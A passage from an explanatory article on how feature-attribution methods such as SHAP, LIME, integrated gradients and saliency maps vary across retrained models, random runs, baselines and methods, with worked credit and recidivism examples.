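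Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar filters from run to run, but they caution that their design can't separate the effect of network type from that of data type. They also suggest that image maps are more likely to overlap by chance, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture is about 307 values, while the top 10% for tabular data is only a handful. This doesn't explain much, because the average chance overlap is 10% in both cases and only the spread around it is smaller for images.

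The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be part of the reason. It was 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the image networks, and both had the same penalty on large weights. In the two-debt example, such a penalty shrinks the starting difference $w_1 - w_2$ at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty strength. That fraction is 100 times as large at the image networks' learning rate, so they may have kept less of their starting weights. Training the tabular networks at several learning rates would test this guess.

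### Why the number of good models is a poor guide

On the tabular data, explanations tended to vary more when fewer models qualified as good. Varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets, because the accuracies were more spread out and fewer networks came close to the best, yet these sets had the most disagreement. This is especially surprising for ambiguity, because adding a model to a set can never lower its ambiguity.

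On images, a looser tolerance admitted many more networks, while the attribution overlap hardly changed.

The size of the Rashomon set depends only on how tightly the models' accuracies cluster. A hundred copies of one network would all qualify, yet their predictions and explanations would be identical. To find out how much its explanations depend on the seed, a lender therefore has to compare the explanations from the retrained models rather than count how many of the models performed well.

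Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the seed for each source of randomness separately. This lets a lender rebuild the same model and reproduce its explanation, but the explanation still depends on arbitrarily chosen seeds.

### Earlier experiments on retrained models

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, had already found that networks with identical architectures could produce distinct explanations after changes such as new starting weights or a new data order. They trained a classifier to tell which of two models an explanation came from, and called the explanations consistent if the classifier had trouble telling them apart. Average consistency was about 33% for the neural networks and 94% for kernel methods, an older family of models that includes the support vector machine. The kernel methods' high score is unsurprising because a support vector machine, like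 penalised logistic regression, has a single best solution for given data and settings, so changing the seed has little effect.

Two models could have low consistency and still highlight the same features, because the classifier can use any regular difference between their two sets of maps, even one too faint for a person to notice.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, always with the same data in the same order, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable, but with most attribution methods the explanations ranged from similar to very different, even when the researchers compared only cases where both networks chose the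 same label.

Top-k disagreement and Euclidean distance usually gave very different results for how much the attributions differed, and which one showed more disagreement varied with the dataset and the method. For example, the attributions (0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.04, 0.05) are only 0.06 apart but share just one of their top two features. A bank that tells applicants its top two reasons would care about the overlap, while an engineer checking whether a retrained model behaves like the old one might prefer the distance.

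Explanations within a Rashomon set may become more stable as the training set grows. Apicella and colleagues cite this finding from *Can we Agree?* (2023), by Poiret, Grigis and colleagues.

### Explaining traffic scenes

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, studied the question using videos of real driving. Given a scene and something the car did, such as steering left, their models had to identify the object that caused the action. A program first turned each scene into a graph of relations between objects, such as "close" or "far". The models took this graph as input instead of pixels, and the SHAP attributions were for its relations.

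The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, and 116 graph neural networks, of which they kept the 32 within 5% of the best. They measured agreement on the order of all the features with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every model ranks them identically. W averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. The average rank correlation between two models was about 0.31 for the trees and about 0.04 for the networks. Some of this disagreement must be about features near the bottom of a list of more than 40, where the order hardly matters.

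Agreement on the most influential features appeared much better. Spieker and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and found the values of 0.6 to 0.9 reassuring. But they appear to set chance agreement at one half, which gives short lists of features a high kappa even when the models name different ones. Suppose two tree models name different features as the most important of 42. They still agree that the other 40 are not the most important, so their observed agreement is 40/42, or 0.95, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5, about 0.9. Kappa calculated this way therefore can't show whether the models agreed on the main reason.

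The networks' average W doubled to 0.14 among predictions that identified the right object, with a maximum of 1. That rise may be partly an artefact as well, because W is always 1 when only one model in a scene gets the answer right. The trees' average rose from 0.32 to 0.40.

### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

All these experiments treat disagreement between explanations as a warning sign, but it is unsafe to conclude that the best explanation method is the one whose maps change least when the network is retrained. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed why in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where they destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed.

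The main test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each replacement. The networks included Inception v3, which is a large network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and smaller ones trained on images of clothing or handwritten digits.

Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. So did Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions to which the last convolutional layer responds. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards the negative values at each layer on the way back, did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, failed too.

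Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In one example, a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible in their output after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

The multiplication by the input explains this. If a white stroke on a black background has the pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1), gradient times input gives $(0, 0, g_3, g_4)$, whatever the gradients $g_1$ to $g_4$ are. The stroke stands out and the background stays blank even if the gradients are noise. Only the signs and sizes of the values within the stroke depend on the network. Someone who sees the highlighted digit might well conclude that the network relied on the right pixels.

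Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed, but the digit remained clearly visible.

To see where such pictures come from, the researchers analysed a network with a single small filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active. That pattern is constant in flat regions and changes at edges, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random. An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps.

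A stable map may therefore show only that the method is insensitive to the model. Two retrained networks may produce the same map because both rely on the same pixels, or because the method would outline the object for any network. Including an untrained network in the comparison would help to distinguish these possibilities. The tabular results of Apicella and colleagues can't come entirely from methods that are insensitive to the model, since the overlap depended on which source of randomness they varied. Their main image results also use plain gradients, which passed the tests.

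Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network. It did as well as plain gradients on this modified test. When an image contains one object, a method that reflects the network and one that traces outlines may highlight the same thing.

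Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change greatly, and takes this as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The test does not support that conclusion, because a method that explained nothing and only used the network's weights to seed a random picture would also give a completely different map after each randomisation.

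## One loan refusal explained twice by the same method

Hwang and colleagues show that two runs of SHAP can disagree even when the trained model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. In their example, a model gives an applicant called Alice a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and she doesn't get the loan. One SHAP run ranks the loan amount, her existing credits and the loan's duration as the top three features, while another ranks her savings, checking account and credit history as the top three.

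Alice is a row in German Credit, a public dataset. Hwang and colleagues explained her refusal five times:

| Feature | Median attribution | Lowest and highest | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
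| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Alice's existing credits were the second most important reason in one run and the eleventh in another, but her case is extreme. Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it ranks in the top 3 in at least four of the five runs. Alice has no stable features, while the median applicant in the dataset has three, the most possible.

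### How SHAP computes an attribution

As before, $v(S)$ is the model's average score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and background data supply the rest. With $d$ features in total, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

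Suppose an applicant has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. Adding the payment history lowers the average risk score by 0.10 when no other feature is present, by 0.16 when only savings are present, by 0.14 when only loan size is present, and by 0.20 when both are. Weighting these changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives the payment history a Shapley value of −0.15.

Each $v(S)$ takes many calls to the model. To find $v$ for payment history alone, the program takes a background row, overwrites its payment history with the applicant's, records the score, and repeats this for every other row. German Credit has 16 features, so there are 65,536 subsets. With all 790 training rows as background data, one applicant's explanation would need almost 52 million scores.

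Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows, as the SHAP documentation often does, and at most 1,024 subsets, which reduces the number of scores to at most 102,400. Their main estimator, Kernel SHAP, approximates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula to the subset averages. Even with these reductions, computing explanations for 9,000 people in a larger credit dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

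Chance can therefore affect the result through the training of the model, the choice of background rows, and the choice of subsets. The choice of subsets matters only when there are too many to try them all. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so Kernel SHAP can use every one.

### How often the list changed

The experiment covered four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, ordinary neural networks, and the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. Hwang and colleagues first kept the trained model fixed and drew the background rows with five different seeds. Separately, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per person.

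The table shows how often two explanations of the same FT-Transformer prediction differed when the background rows were drawn at random. A change of order within the top 3 doesn't count as a difference.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Top-3 lists differ | Top features differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
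| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The FT-Transformer had the highest top-3 rates of the five model types. On German Credit and Diabetes, the main reason usually stayed the same, and most changes were further down the list. On Give Me Some Credit, the main reason differed between two runs 42.9% of the time, and for 67.7% of people it was not the same in all five runs.

Having more features can make this much worse. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top-3 lists differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons, even though each explanation was limited to ten features.

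Retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. Hwang and colleagues think that models trained on limited data can differ more from one another. A lender with 45,000 records may therefore gain more from giving SHAP more computation than from stabilising its training.

Brunet and colleagues excluded variation between SHAP runs from their results, and their models retrained with different seeds still showed 35.6% top-3 disagreement on Give Me Some Credit with background rows as the baseline. The 49% here comes from rerunning SHAP on a single model. The two experiments used different models and slightly different measures, but disagreement between runs is clearly not minor compared with disagreement between models.

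### Why the vectors look stable

Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between attribution vectors, and by that measure almost nothing had changed. Their reference level was the typical distance between two random divisions of the same total attribution. By their formula, the lowest reference level for German Credit is about 0.13. The share of pairs whose distance exceeded the reference level rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in the main comparison.

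As with the retrained networks, two vectors can be close together and still have different top features. When features are nearly tied, the whole top 3 can change. Suppose one run gives six features the attributions (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), and another gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06). The top-3 lists share no features, but the vectors are only 0.024 apart.

The two runs can fairly be said to agree, since both find six features of nearly equal importance, but an applicant who receives only three names can't see this near-tie. A lender that shows only lists therefore needs to measure changes in the lists. Alice's results also include changes too large to dismiss as near-ties, such as the jump from 0.004 to 0.084 for her existing credits.

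### Confident predictions

A lender can't rely on a model's confidence to judge whether an explanation is stable. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the rankings varied more for the confident ones in several model types.

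The sum property may explain this. Only 6.7% of people in that dataset default, so if the average score is also about 0.067, the attributions for a person with a 2% predicted risk add up to about −0.05. If ten features share that total without large opposing contributions, many of the gaps between their attributions will be tiny, and a little sampling noise can reorder the features. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that small gaps are responsible, but their experiment doesn't show that the rarity of default is the cause.

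### More rows and better samplers

Using more background rows reduces the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of differing top-3 lists for the FT-Transformer from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced the measured disagreement to roughly zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of the lists for the neural models still differed with all 790 rows. Every run has the same background when all rows are used, so the remaining differences presumably come from the choice of subsets.

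Choosing the 100 rows more carefully had mixed results. Compress Then Explain (CTE) selects a small set of rows to closely match the distribution of the full data. It reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but disagreement rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes, to 4.9% and 7.3%. Another sampler draws equal numbers of rows from five bands of predicted risk. Whether the rows were chosen at random, by CTE or from these bands, the top-3 lists on Give Me Some Credit still differed in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the sampler and the model.

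K-means, which summarises the training data with 100 cluster centres, made repeated runs agree much more closely, but they tended to agree on a different answer from the one the full data give. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, k-means gave a different top-3 list from the full data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. Hwang and colleagues point out that the cluster centres form a different background distribution, so k-means estimates a different Shapley value. A lender that chose its sampler by stability alone would therefore end up with the one furthest from the full-data result.

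The k-means comparison is less clear for neural networks, because some of the sampled and full-data runs don't correspond to the same model output. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The seed setting meant to control the choice of subsets had no effect when Kernel SHAP sampled them, so the German Credit results mix two sources of randomness. The reference levels depend on assumptions about what random explanations look like. The main analysis uses only 100 background rows and covers only SHAP. They advise running the explainer several times and reporting the spread, an idea that other researchers have developed into credible intervals for attributions.

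### The same applicant with three baselines

The k-means result mixes sampling error with the effect of the baseline choice, and the two need separate treatment. Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the Shapley value it is meant to estimate, and more computation reduces it. The choice of baseline determines which Shapley value is being estimated, and more computation cannot determine which baseline to use.

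The distinction is easy to see in a linear model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP value of feature $i$ in such a model as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its average in the background data. With a single baseline person, $\mu_i$ is that person's value for the feature.

Let the risk score be $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is the number of open loans and $x_2$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with four loans and two missed payments scores 14.

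| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution to loans | Attribution to missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| (5, 1) | 13 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The open loans are the main reason for the high score in the first row and a minor reason in the second. In the third row they count in the applicant's favour, because the baseline person has five loans and the applicant has only four. The calculations involve no randomness, and all three explanations are exactly right about the same model. The first explains why the applicant scores higher than someone with no loans, the second why the applicant scores higher than someone with three loans and a clean record, and the third why the applicant scores higher than someone with five loans and a missed payment.

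Suppose the lender instead uses a background of past applicants, who have three open loans on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The exact attribution to open loans is then 2. With a random sample of 100 background rows, the sample average has a standard error of 0.5, so the attribution is typically off by about 1. With 10,000 rows, the typical error is 0.1. Adding rows brings the estimate closer to 2, not to 8, the attribution for a baseline of no loans.

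*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, and is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as *the* attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, and notes that maps from different baselines need not be correlated. The lender would then tell Alice whom it compared her with, as well as which features ranked highest.

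### Several definitions of the Shapley value

A common argument for SHAP is that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this uniqueness is of limited use in practice. The Shapley value is unique only for a given definition of $v(S)$, and researchers have used several definitions that give very different results.

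One definition fills in the missing features from a single baseline. Another averages over many baselines drawn from the data, as Hwang and colleagues did in their main experiments. A third, the conditional version, averages the model's score only over records that match the applicant on the features in $S$. It avoids impossible combinations, such as a stated debt of 2 with a credit-bureau debt of 0 when the two are always equal, but it can attribute part of the score to a feature the model ignores.

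Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the score is $x_2^2$ and the model never uses $x_1$. Nearly all records are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average score is about 2.5. One very rare record is (5, 5), with a score of 25. Knowing either $x_1 = 5$ or $x_2 = 5$ is enough to identify that record and its score. The conditional version therefore divides the difference of 22.5 from the average equally between the two features, and the unused $x_1$ gets 11.25.

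The same problem appeared in a linear model of diabetes progression that uses three of ten features. The conditional version also gave attributions to the seven features the model doesn't use. It was very sensitive to noise as well. Adding a tiny amount of noise makes every record unique, so any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features then get the same attribution.

This choice of definition also affects model-induced multiplicity. In the earlier example of the lender with two identical debt records, if the average past debt is 1, filling in features from independent background rows gives the applicant at (2, 2) attributions of (1, 0) for the model $x_1$, (0, 1) for the model $x_2$, and (0.5, 0.5) for their average. The conditional version gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three. The explanations now agree, but they no longer show which debt record the deployed model uses, and an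 applicant needs to know this to correct the record behind the refusal.

The conditional version can also give different explanations from one run to the next. In a small comparison on the Diabetes dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that repeated conditional estimates for the FT-Transformer disagreed on the top feature 5.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for ordinary Kernel SHAP. The two estimators had different settings, so the difference may not come from the conditioning.

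### Choosing a baseline

Tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes. Because choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions, someone has to choose the comparison for a reason.

For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest setting the baseline to the applicant's own values for features the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get attributions of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on. In the earlier example, if the number of loans couldn't change, the baseline could be (4, 0), which gives the attributions (0, 6). This may be useful advice, but it would be a poor way to check for discrimination, because age would get an attribution of zero even if the model relied heavily on it.

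In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose looking for the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between outcomes. This fits a refusal well, because the attributions then add up to the distance between the applicant's score and the cut-off, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total. If the cut-off in the example is 10, then (2, 2) and (4, 2/3) both lie on the boundary. The first gives the attributions (4, 0) and the second gives (0, 4). Choosing the nearest boundary point would settle which baseline to use only after someone had decided how a difference of one loan compares with a difference of one missed payment. The paper's experiments are mainly on artificial examples, so there is little evidence yet about how well the method works for credit.

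### Baselines for images

Integrated gradients needs a baseline too, and for images this is often a black picture. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from this baseline, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if it belongs to the object the network recognised. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates with several colours that pixels matching the baseline colour get zero attribution.

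The article also gives a medical example, in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

None of the alternatives is clearly best. A blurred copy of the image gives less weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours. The picture furthest from the original avoids the blindness to colour, but it doesn't represent missing information because it contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, and those pixels then get almost no attribution. Averaging over many training images reduces that problem but needs more samples to converge than a single baseline does. The sum property holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose between them.

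The article also tested the baselines by removing the pixels ranked highest under each one and recording how far the network's score fell. But the experimenter has to replace the removed pixels with something, which again requires deciding what "missing" means. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

### Noise levels and neighbourhoods

SmoothGrad has two settings, the number of noisy copies and the noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the average settles after about 50 to 70 copies, but that the noise level determines the value it settles on.

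The earlier score shows why. It rises by 2 per unit up to $x_1 = 1$ and then stays flat. For the applicant at $x_1 = 2$, SmoothGrad gives 2 times the share of noisy copies with $x_1$ below 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the result is about 0.05 for a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.32 for a standard deviation of 1, and 0.62 for a standard deviation of 2. These results would still differ with an unlimited number of copies.

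Using more than the default 50 copies can still change a SmoothGrad map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared maps made with 50 copies against maps made with up to 800. The maps could look stable while their pixel values still changed.

LIME has more settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the standard version for tables draws and weights its altered copies. It divides each feature into bins, four by default, and draws the copies across those bins. A copy with $m$ features outside the applicant's own bins gets the weight

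$$e^{-m/(2\nu^2)},$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth or kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood. With $\nu = 1$, a copy that differs in four features has a weight of 0.14. With $\nu = 0.5$, its weight is 0.0003, and it has practically no effect on the explanation.

The most frequent criticism of LIME is that repeated runs give different results, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Using more copies addresses this. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. However, those values depend on the bandwidth, and at certain bandwidths a feature's coefficient can cancel out to zero.

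Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that the default bandwidth of 0.75 comes with no explanation, and that changing it can drastically alter the attributions. On a wine dataset with binning switched off, a bandwidth of 0.1 gave coefficients of zero, probably because almost every copy then has a negligible weight and very little data influences the fit.

A wide neighbourhood is also a risky default. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening it made repeated runs agree more but made the linear formula a worse match for the model near the applicant. As with k-means, a lender could get a more stable explanation but learn less about what it wanted to know.

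Bansal and colleagues compared how the seed and the settings affect LIME's explanations for images, where the features are patches of pixels. They scored each explanation by how quickly the network's confidence rose as they added the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image. Changing the number of patches made the average score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference for any one explanation, because they averaged over 1,735 images before measuring the variation. Averaging shrinks seed errors by a factor of about 42 if they are independent from image to image, but it doesn't shrink the effect of changing the number of patches if that effect is similar across images. For a single image, the ratio could be closer to 3.

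## Six explanation methods applied to the same recidivism predictions

The conflicting explanations of Alice's refusal all came from one method, SHAP. Data scientists often run several methods on the same prediction, and those can conflict too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this conflict the "disagreement problem", a term researchers still use. They asked data scientists what counts as disagreement, measured it for the six methods described earlier (LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad), and asked people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on.

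### What data scientists count as disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always explain a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen disagreement between methods. Both proportions are probably higher than among data scientists generally, because the researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists.

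Almost all of the interviewees (24) thought that attribution values can't be compared across methods, since LIME gives the coefficients of a linear formula and SHAP gives parts of a total. Instead, they compared the set of top features, the order of those features (18 people), their signs (19), and the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that differed on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against it.

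Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, including sign agreement and the top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement. Suppose two methods explain one defendant's risk score, and rank the features by size, ignoring sign:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prior offences, 0.5 | prior offences, 0.6 |
| 2 | age, −0.4 | age, 0.5 |
| 3 | time in jail, 0.3 | type of charge, 0.3 |
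| 4 | type of charge, 0.2 | sex, 0.2 |
| 5 | sex, 0.1 | time in jail, 0.1 |

For the top 4 features, and then for all five, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-4 lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
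| Rank correlation | similarity of the two full orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order | 8/10 |

So the same two explanations have an agreement of one quarter or four fifths, depending on the measure. Rank agreement is especially strict. The lists A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A contain the same features but have a rank agreement of zero.

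### Which methods agreed on COMPAS

The COMPAS data cover 4,937 defendants. The models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had rated each defendant as high or low risk, not whether the defendant would reoffend. They used seven features: age, sex, race, prior offences, time in jail, type of charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. A court can't know the last of these when it makes its decision, so the models are useful for comparing explanation methods but not for assessing defendants.

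Krishna and colleagues tried to keep sampling noise out of the comparison. They used 3,000 altered copies for LIME and 1,500 steps or samples for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The dataset's seven features have only 128 subsets, so Kernel SHAP could use every one and compute exact Shapley values. Its sampling error therefore can't explain why it disagreed with other methods here.

Among the four gradient-based methods, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. This pattern held for every measure, every number of top features and every model to which the methods applied, but an average over all pairs of methods hides it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, summarises the whole study as median rank correlations below 0.5 between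 methods that people treat as interchangeable.

For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. These pairs could still have a positive average correlation across all defendants. Krishna and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 with retrained models, in which the count was 14 of 15. Kernel SHAP used 2,000 samples in that version, which should still leave little sampling error because there are only 128 subsets to cover.

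Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, partly because even random rankings would score higher on them. Two lists of five features drawn from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, but only 1/7, or 0.14, on rank agreement.

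Rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer. Krishna and colleagues present this as growing disagreement, but it also means that the methods agreed most about the features at the very top. Rank agreement for the top k is the average match rate over positions 1 to k, so it can fall only if the added positions match less often than the earlier ones.

The explanation methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features in this version, than on COMPAS, which has seven. The researchers suggest that this is because more features allow more possible rankings. Rank agreement expected by chance is indeed lower on German Credit, at 1/20 compared with 1/7 on COMPAS.

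### Why the gradient methods form two groups

The two groups differ because gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply the slopes by the feature's value, or by its distance from the baseline, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad use the slopes alone. (Later theoretical work derives both groups from one general formula.)

The two groups can conflict even on a linear model. With the earlier risk score $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and an applicant who has four open loans and two missed payments, plain gradients give (2, 3), which ranks missed payments first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both give (8, 6), which ranks open loans first. The rankings agreed in the earlier linear example, at (2, 2), because both features had the same value.

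This also undermines an assumption of many interviewees, who accepted that the numbers measure different things but expected the rankings to match. A ranking is only the numbers put in order, so there is no reason to expect the same order when one method ranks features by the effect of one more unit and the other by the effect of all the units the applicant has.

Curved models add another source of conflict, as with the earlier score that rises and then stays flat. With a second feature, the flat part can also change which feature comes first. Let

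$$f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the number of prior offences and $x_2$ is the number of years since some reference date. The first offence raises the score by 1 and further offences add nothing. A defendant at (3, 2) has a score of 1.2.

At that point, the gradient is (0, 0.1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), then multiplies each average by the change in that feature. The slope in $x_1$ is 1 for the first third of the line, until the number of offences reaches 1, and 0 afterwards. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives an attribution of 1. The slope in $x_2$ is always 0.1, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.2.

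| Method | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0 | 0.1 | $x_2$ |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.2 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | $x_1$ |
| SHAP from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | $x_1$ |

With a narrow neighbourhood and no binning, LIME's result is close to the plain gradient.

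Removing one offence from this defendant's record would leave the score at 1.2, but removing all three would lower it to 0.2. A defendant who wants to know whether the offences mattered would presumably find the gradient of zero misleading.

Gradient times input misses $x_1$ here, just as the plain gradient does, so it must have grouped with integrated gradients on COMPAS because of the multiplication rather than this kind of flattening. The two methods' strong agreement suggests that the COMPAS models' slopes usually changed little between the baseline and the defendants' records.

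Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression. They suggest that a more complex model makes it harder for each method to find the true explanation, so the methods err in different ways. That may happen with LIME, which approximates a curved function with a linear one. But in the linear example, the methods rank the two features differently even though there is no approximation error.

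### News text and images

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a network to sort news items into four topics, with each word as a feature. They compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, although random orders of about 44 words would match in only 2% of positions. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for plain gradients and gradient times input.

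That pair disagreed strongly on the tabular data, so the methods don't always fall into the same two groups. On the news items, the gradient-based methods all correlated well with one another and less well with LIME and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP agreed least with the other methods, with rank correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. For these items it sampled 500 of the trillions of possible word combinations, but the researchers report that more samples didn't change the attributions significantly.

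On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. They explained the predictions using whole segments of each picture, and the researchers took these segments from an existing dataset. The close agreement isn't surprising, because both methods fit a weighted linear formula to altered versions of the picture and differ mainly in how they weight those versions.

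The gradient-based methods worked on single pixels, where the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. This comparison differs from the one between LIME and SHAP in both the methods and the size of the features, so the two results do not show that LIME and SHAP are reliable on images and gradients are not. A pixel-level ranking also orders thousands of neighbouring pixels that may matter about equally.

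### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. According to the 2024 version, 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two groups are not independent. Each participant saw five pairs, judged how much the two explanations agreed, and said which one they would rely on if there was any disagreement.

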